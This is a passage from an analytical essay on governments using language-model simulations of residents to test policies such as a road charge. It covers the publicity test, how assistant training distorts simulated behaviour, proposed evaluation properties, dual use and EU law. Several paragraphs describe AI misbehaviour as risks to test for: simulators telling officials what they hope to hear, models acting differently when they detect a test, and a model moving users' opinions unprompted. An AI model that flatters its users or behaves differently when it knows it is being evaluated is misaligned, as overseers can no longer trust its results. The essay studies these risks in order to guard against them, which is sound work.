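Running the simulation again with the payers informed is a version of an old test. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. Thaler and Sunstein, borrowing a similar principle from the philosopher John Rawls, would bar a government from any policy it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens.

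The test doesn't rule out every method that works without people noticing. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues told people filling in forms about end-of-life care that the form had a default option that might influence them. The default still had much of its effect, so a nudge like that can pass the test, unlike the business levy.

But an average can hide opposition among a small group of payers. If the levy fell only on the 5% of residents who are home carers, and their acceptance dropped from 70% to 10% when they found out, the citywide figure would fall by just three points, to 67%. The council should therefore look at the payers separately. It can't give them a veto, since few smokers would vote for a tobacco tax, but it can measure how far their acceptance falls when they find out. That fall is 60 points for the carers and close to zero for smokers,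 who know about the tax and dislike it whether or not the government reminds them.

Telling people what they will pay also doesn't help them to organise. The council could introduce the charge one district at a time, so that there are never enough angry drivers in one place to fill a meeting. Every driver would know the price, so the policy would pass a test based only on costs. A test that also required the council to publish its reason for the timetable would catch this. The council could publicly defend starting with the districts where the buses are ready, but not choosing a timetable to keep opponents apart.

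A policy can pass the test and still be unfair. Even when everyone is fully informed, a majority may accept a charge that falls on a minority it dislikes. Kant saw this problem and pointed out that a ruler with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide anything.

The test can also reject good policies. In Stockholm, only about a third of residents supported a congestion charge shortly before a trial began in January 2006. After several months of living with the charge, a narrow majority voted to keep it. Before the trial, drivers could easily imagine the payments but not the quieter streets. The policy would probably have failed the test in an informed simulation run in 2005, and the simulation might have been right about opinion at the time. When a good policy fails the test, a trial followed by a vote is better than concealment, because residents can still reject the policy.

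Some secrecy is legitimate too. A tax office, for example, can't announce whose accounts it will inspect. The usual solution is to publish the rule and keep only the particular case secret, for a limited time. Citizens can then debate whether random inspections are acceptable without knowing who will be inspected next. But nobody could publicly defend a rule that lets councils hide a levy for as long as residents fail to notice it.

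The simulator may also have overstated the drop from 70% to 30%, because simulated people tend to exaggerate treatment effects. If the real drop were half as large, informed acceptance would be 50%, and if it were a fifth as large, 62%. The simulator could instead have understated the drop. Models are poor at playing people who don't know something, so a simulated tenant may already suspect that landlords will pass on the levy. That would make acceptance before the explanation too low and the drop too small. The result also depends on how the explanation is worded, and the council that wants the levy would be writing it.

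The council can avoid most of these errors by surveying a few hundred real residents and telling half of them beforehand who pays. A council with nothing to hide loses little by doing this, so reluctance to do it would be a reason for suspicion.

### What a simulator adds to an old practice

Governments anticipated opposition long before simulators existed. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, supposedly compared taxation to plucking a goose for the most feathers with the least hissing. Anticipating opposition can also serve the public. Under what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, citizens influence an official who drops a bad idea for fear of their response, even if they never speak up. A council that uses a simulator to find the home carers and exempt them is also responding to a reaction it anticipates, but with a better tool.

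Hiding costs doesn't require AI either. In *E-ZTax* (2009), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied American toll roads that replaced cash with electronic payment, which makes drivers less aware of what they pay. She estimated that tolls ended up 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been.

But older ways of anticipating opposition usually warned the opponents. A minister who leaks a tax plan to test reactions also tells the public about it, and members of a focus group can phone a newspaper. Simulated residents can't alert anyone, so the council could work through every objection in private and finish the policy before any real carer knew there was something to object to.

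A simulator can also test far more versions of a policy than a committee could discuss. A charge with ten features and four options for each has 4¹⁰ possible versions, or just over a million. If hiding a cost raises the score, a search through all of them will probably find a way to hide it. Officials may not notice that the winning version hides a cost, because it will look like a list of dates, thresholds and billing arrangements. *PolicySim* moved its users' average opinion on abortion without being instructed to, and El and Zou's speechwriting models became more populist when trained only to win simulated votes.

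A simulator's poor accuracy only partly protects the public from this use. A hidden levy that 70% of simulated residents support may cause uproar when real residents read the first newspaper story about it. But even a simulator that predicts protest poorly can show that people object less to costs they can't see, as long as it gets the direction of the effect right.

Simulation could in one respect make this kind of design easier to expose than it was in Colbert's day, because it leaves a file with the objective, the versions tested and their scores, where a minister's private guess about who will object leaves no record. If the council has to keep that file and publish it with the policy, a journalist can see that it chose a levy with a benefit of 40 over a charge with a benefit of 90, and ask why.

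## Model properties and rules proposed as safeguards

Even if a council publishes its objective and every version it tested, its simulator may have given inaccurate predictions of how residents would respond. Researchers have therefore proposed requirements for the model as well as rules for the people who use it.

Anthis and colleagues name five problems for simulators. Simulated people may be too alike (diversity), and the simulator may be systematically wrong about particular groups (bias). It may also say whatever pleases the user (sycophancy), give human answers for reasons no human has (alienness), or do well on familiar questions but badly on new ones (generalisation). Training models to be good assistants can make the first three problems worse.

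### How assistant training changes the answers

A base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, will continue a furious thread about parking fines in the same furious tone. Post-training turns it into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that are correct or that human raters like. Raters tend to like calm and helpful answers, so the assistant gives more of them.

In a common form of this training, the ideal result is

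$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the rating of that answer, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the assistant closer to the base model. Suppose the base model gives a calm answer 60% of the time and an angry one 40% of the time, and raters score the calm answer higher by $2\beta$. Training multiplies the odds of a calm answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and only 8% of answers are still angry. A persona that describes an angry resident will bring some of the anger back, but not necessarily the right amount.

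Anthis and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do and, unlike people, followed a simple instruction to trust them. Training a model to avoid gender stereotypes can also make a simulation less accurate. About 90% of the chief executives of America's largest companies are men, but a model trained this way may make half of its simulated executives women.

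*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of base models and assistants. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well open-weight models predicted each response. Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison, whether it taught the model to follow instructions, reason or handle images. The average effects were small, with Cohen's *d* between 0.07 and 0.14. But for instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving.

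Assistants' more uniform answers may be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it. A model that had only become more uniform would still pick the most common human answer as often as before, and these models picked it less often.

The loss seems to be much larger when people are responding to how someone has treated them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base models and assistants predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good, and over 20 rounds the buyer learns how far to trust the seller. Telling the models to play a selfish person hardly helped the assistants, which still predicted worse in 100 of 106 comparisons in the bargaining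 and negotiation games.

In one-round games, the assistants made the better predictions about four times as often as the base models. Shapira and colleagues think post-training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave, which works reasonably well for first encounters but misses retaliation and grudges. Assistants may therefore mispredict how residents would respond to a council that proposes a road charge two years after breaking a promise about bus fares.

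Models are particularly weak at playing selfish characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters and scored how well they stayed in character. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, but most of the drop came between flawed, well-meaning characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. Other language models did the scoring, and they may have missed some of the same things. Still, the weakness matters for simulating responses to a policy such as a road charge, because many opponents are looking after their own interests, though few are villains.

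Simulated people also rarely give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that they failed to lose interest in the specific cases where the real customer did, rather than being too positive in every case. A council can't correct this by subtracting ten points from everyone's predicted support, because that won't show which residents are about to lose patience. According to *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), simulated users are also more polite than real ones, who write more bluntly and emotionally, especially about failed deliveries.

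### Where assistant training helps

The evidence is mixed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of surveys and experiments, asking each model to predict how a group's answers would divide. Among larger models, assistants did better than base models. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

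Post-training helped most on questions where people largely agree and became harmful once they disagreed enough, which for a question with two answers meant a split closer than roughly 76% to 24%. Hu and colleagues estimate that following instructions better added 6.5 points on average and less varied answers took away 1.7. Assistants therefore tend to do worse than base models on questions like a council's about a charge that divides the city almost evenly. Even the best models often did worse than a guess that every answer was equally common on questions about conspiracy theories and Machiavellian attitudes.

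The two large comparisons probably disagree because they used different tasks. Binz and colleagues had models continue the transcript of one person's session, which is close to what base models are trained to do. Hu and colleagues asked models for the answers of a whole group, and assistants are better at interpreting such requests. Hu and colleagues also had the assistants state percentages but took the base models' answers from next-word probabilities, which may have favoured the assistants.

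Base models are difficult to use for simulation. Given the start of an online survey, a base model may write more questions instead of answering as a resident, and companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. Fine-tuning on human behaviour is more promising. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model on tasks outside its training data (*d* = 0.28). On SimBench, however, Centaur scored 8.5, while the ordinary assistant built from the same base model scored 16.6.

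Researchers can also alter a model while it is running. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model reflect on the same conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, then subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. Adding the difference back while the model played a user made its messages shorter and more casual. The model also predicted that the user would give up in 67% of conversations instead of 48%, but it predicted the right moment in at most 5.9% of them. In a simulated tutoring task, the method exaggerated users' behaviour by about 18 percentage points. A council that used it to make overly polite simulated residents angrier could easily make them too hostile. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found a similar danger in written personas. The instructions about a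 simulated person, and not just the demographic labels, were the main cause of polarised networks.

### Five properties and how to test them

A simulator used to test policies would need to represent minority views faithfully, report its uncertainty and give stable answers when someone rewords the prompt. It should also not skew its answers towards what officials hope to hear, or behave differently when it detects a test.

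The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* tests whether a model's predictions of a group's survey answers are accurate, whether they improve with new information about the group, and whether they are equally good for all groups. "Digital twin" here means a model of a group, not of one person. The model receives a description of a group, such as young urban American women, and the group's real answers to earlier questions. It then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and the framework compares the prediction with the real percentages. The framework is a pilot built on surveys about AI, and its developers plan to rank models publicly. eWEEK notes that institutions have no shared standard for what counts as "representative enough".

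Faithful minority views are the property that the framework tests most directly, because it looks at the whole spread of answers and compares groups. The way a test counts errors still matters. SimBench, which also compares spreads, uses in its simplest form

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the real split, $Q$ the predicted one and $U$ an equal split, and TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between two splits. Suppose 90% of a district supports a bus lane and 10% opposes it. A simulator that predicts 80% and 20% scores 75, and so does one that predicts 100% and 0%. The council would learn from the first that it has opponents and from the second that it has none, so a test for policy use should report missing minorities separately.

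It should also report which groups the simulator represents badly. In another version of the Columbia study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In SimBench, scores fell by 9.9 points when models were asked to simulate groups defined by how religious they were, and by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender.

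The framework specifies percentages, but these describe how people divide, not how reliable the prediction is. A model can predict a 60–40 split whether or not it has good evidence for one. Testing stated uncertainty requires ranges like those in Vivalt's test of forecasts. The ranges must also be narrow enough to be useful, because a range of 0% to 100% is always correct.

Shor and colleagues have shown how to test for stability by reordering a prompt without changing its facts. A supplier could run every question in twenty such versions and publish how much the answers vary. The test has to distinguish changes that should affect the answers from those that should not. Real people may well answer differently about a "tax" and a "charge", so a simulator that gave the same answer to both could be wrong. The framework's test of new information guards against a model that is stable but useless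 because it never changes its answers.

None of the framework's three tests checks whether the model tailors its answers to the user. Anthis and colleagues warn that a capable model may work out which result a researcher wants and supply it. An analyst could check for this by adding one sentence to the instructions. In half the runs, it would say that the report is for a councillor who hopes to introduce the charge, and in the other half, for one who hopes to stop it. The personas, leaflet and question would stay the same. If support were 58% in the first half and 49% in the second, the nine-point difference would be due to a sentence that no resident would see. Leaving the council's hopes out of the prompt is sensible but may not be enough, because an enthusiastic leaflet reveals them anyway.

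Whether a model recognises a test is the hardest of the five to check. Anthis and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could give accurate results while developers are evaluating it and pleasing ones once it is in use. Public benchmarks are poor at detecting this because their questions are recognisable as benchmark questions. A council that puts 200 questions to its simulator each year could instead pick 20 of them at random and ask real residents those 20 afterwards. The prompts would give no sign of which questions the council planned to check. If the simulator did much worse on these than on published tests, the council would know not to rely on the published score, although the gap could also arise because the model had memorised answers to the published tests.

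### An accurate simulator is easier to misuse

Suppose unpaid parking fines double after a month, and a simulator correctly predicts that a third of pensioners will overlook a fine if the letter arrives in August. The council could use this prediction to send reminders in September, or to raise more money by sending all its fines in August. A more accurate prediction would make either plan more effective.

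*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* gives two examples of this dual use. A simulated crowd can show where an evacuation is likely to fail, which is also where an attacker could do the most harm. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour can help a government improve their access to schools and health care, or find the most effective way to deport them.

The faults of assistant models as simulators give the public some accidental protection, because a model that can't play a conspiracy theorist is less useful to someone who wants to recruit one. The protection is weak, since GPT-4 could still help to identify the most damaging anti-vaccine posts, and the same faults hinder a health agency just as much as they hinder the people spreading rumours. Keeping simulators inaccurate on purpose would also mean designing policies for residents who are calmer and more generous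 than the real ones.

A supplier could instead restrict the software's objective, so that it searches only for policies with a high net benefit or for those that people would accept after learning who pays. The second objective is a numerical version of the publicity test. Either restriction would prevent a council from arriving at a hidden levy by accident, but a council that wanted the levy could still enter the versions one at a time, record how many simulated residents objected to each, and choose the one with the fewest objections.

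A supplier could also restrict the output, for example by giving only citywide results and refusing to rank messages by the harm they do. But an official can often reconstruct a missing result. If predicted support is 53% for the whole city and 55% without the 5% of residents who are home carers, support among the carers must be

$$\frac{53 - 0.95\times 55}{0.05} = 15\%$$

Blocking such comparisons would also prevent the council from discovering that the carers need an exemption.

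Restricting who can use a simulation works better against fraudsters and foreign influence campaigns. The Stanford team, for instance, planned to review researchers before letting them question individual agents. But a commercial supplier would probably approve a government, and anyone can use an open-weight model without approval.

For governments, restricting the objective is probably the most useful of these, provided the council must also publish the objective and a complete log of what it tried. Outsiders could then see whether officials had worked around the restriction. Output limits make most sense for digital twins, because their predictions are about a real person. Rules could also restrict which decisions can rely on simulations. Novelli told Karpas that a party shouldn't rely on simulated focus groups to decide whether to enter an alliance, however it obtained them.

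### Three preconditions and a public report

Luo, Arora and Guirado, of the University of California, Berkeley, also want to restrict the use of simulations in decisions, rather than the technology itself. They wrote *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* for PoliSim, a workshop at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026. The paper sets three conditions that a simulation should meet before it informs an important decision.

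Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Suppose a city has inspected benefit claims mostly in its immigrant district, so its records show more fraud there. A simulator built on those records will predict more fraud there too, and checking the prediction against the records will appear to confirm it. If an official report then publishes the figure, later models may be calibrated to it. Luo and colleagues would not give a simulation of a marginalised group any significant role unless its builders had worked with the community on the data, checked the results against residents' own accounts and stated what the model can't capture. If the builders could not do this, the official record would have to say prominently that the simulation does not apply to that group.

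The next condition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Residents should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. After the simulation, they should receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest them.

Residents could tell the council's analyst that the last bus leaves at seven, which no census file will show. But drivers may sincerely say that they'll give up their cars and then keep driving, and a simulator that predicted this would be right. Luo and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for predictions of behaviour, when they treat any difference between the simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. A council also has to decide whose account represents a district in which 60% oppose the charge and 40% support it.

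The last condition is accountability. The public record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked the results. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control the checking, and people affected by the decision should be able to challenge it. Without such a record, the developer, the buyer and the minister can blame one another. American discrimination law may also be little help, because a claim requires a decision traceable to an identifiable body. The study that Electric Twin paid for and its co-founder helped to lead would not count as independent checking under this rule.

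Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". A report would explain who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was sufficient. It would name the people qualified to interpret the results, and developers would update it with the successes and failures of each use. The idea comes from model cards, the short documents that describe an AI model's performance and limits. Their list of questions omits what the user tried to maximise and which versions were rejected. Adding those two would make the report much more useful for exposing a hidden levy.

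Compliance with the proposal is voluntary. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, and argue that voluntary norms can work while few people build or use them. Such norms may work for university projects, but they seem less likely to work for companies that have raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and a ministry that tests messages in secret has a reason not to write a report. Governments could make the report a condition of buying a simulator, which would cover private tests run on purchased software but not tests that officials run themselves on an open-weight model.

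### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

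The EU amended the Act in 2026. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes two new bans that start on 2 December 2026. They concern AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and material depicting child sexual abuse, so they do not apply to message testing.

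The council with the £8 charge is British, so the Act would not normally bind it. An Irish council with the same plan would have to comply, but the ban would probably not stop it from testing messages privately, because simulated residents are not people whom the system can manipulate or harm. If officials then printed the leaflet that tested best, a lawyer could argue that the simulator was part of a manipulative system, since the ban covers effects as well as intentions. The lawyer would still have to show that the leaflet was deceptive enough to impair people's judgement and likely to do significant harm. Paying a few hundred euros a year through higher rents might not count as significant harm. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would cover much of what an armed force might do with a simulated population.

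The Act separately classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. This brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The category excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign. According to AKOS, the rules for this category begin to apply on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

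A simulator whose results only campaign staff see seems to fall under that exception, even if the staff use those results to choose every word that voters read. A model that writes speeches for voters, like the ones El and Zou trained, would be more likely to count as high-risk. It is odd to treat the two differently, because El and Zou's simulated voters determined what the speech-writing models learned. A government's use of either tool to promote a tax outside an election or referendum would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

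The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice that identifies who paid, how much, and which election or law the message concerns. Advertisers who use personal data to target political messages online need people's explicit consent, and they may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political opinion. They must also explain the targeting, including whether they used AI.

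This regulation covers campaigns about laws as well as elections, so it could apply to a paid campaign for a road charge. Official information from a public authority is exempt unless the authority designed it to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. A leaflet urging residents to back the council's own proposal might therefore lose the exemption. But the regulation's main duties concern messages that reach the public, so a message that the council tests and discards needs no notice. When a notice is required, it doesn't have to mention that the council chose the wording by testing it on 10,000 simulated people.

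Data protection law can cover private tests because it applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, even if it publishes nothing. A council in Ireland or Britain that built digital twins from residents' survey answers would need a legal basis for doing so, separate from the kind of consent that the Stanford team obtained. The council could avoid most data protection obligations by drawing its personas from published census tables instead. Residents may also be able to request the results under freedom of information law, though they would first have to suspect that the results exist.

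### Company policies and polling codes

AI companies can forbid uses that the law allows, and they can see the prompts that customers send to their servers. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic also used to prohibit campaigning and lobbying in general, but since September 2025 its policy has focused on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting. Anthropic can also agree to different terms with selected government customers.

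A finance ministry that tests a leaflet about its own tax is probably not campaigning or lobbying under these policies. Rules against deception would apply more clearly, but the company might not notice a breach, because each prompt would contain a persona, a leaflet and a question, much like ordinary market research. The leaflet for the business levy says truthfully that drivers will pay nothing to enter the centre, but OpenAI could not tell from the prompt that two thirds of residents will pay in another way. Companies can more easily stop larger and more obvious projects, as OpenAI did when its system rejected El and Zou's election training job. A ministry could still run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the company that made the model could not see how it was being used.

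Pollsters' codes deal mainly with honesty about where figures come from. The American Association for Public Opinion Research requires its members to disclose who paid for the research they release, how they chose the respondents and what they asked. Members of the British Polling Council must publish their question wording and detailed results once a poll becomes public, even if it was a private poll that the client later released. The international code of the research association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce, revised in 2025, also calls for openness about AI and synthetic data. The Living Library's *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences* summarises similar advice that communications staff should use AI to improve their research design but keep samples of real people as the standard.

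A firm that followed these codes could not have presented Aaru's simulated finding about doctors and nurses as what a majority of people had said. But the codes bind only members, and government communications offices usually aren't members. If the council hires a member firm, the firm must tell the council that the respondents were simulated. The council can then choose its leaflet without publishing the results or telling residents that it ran the test.
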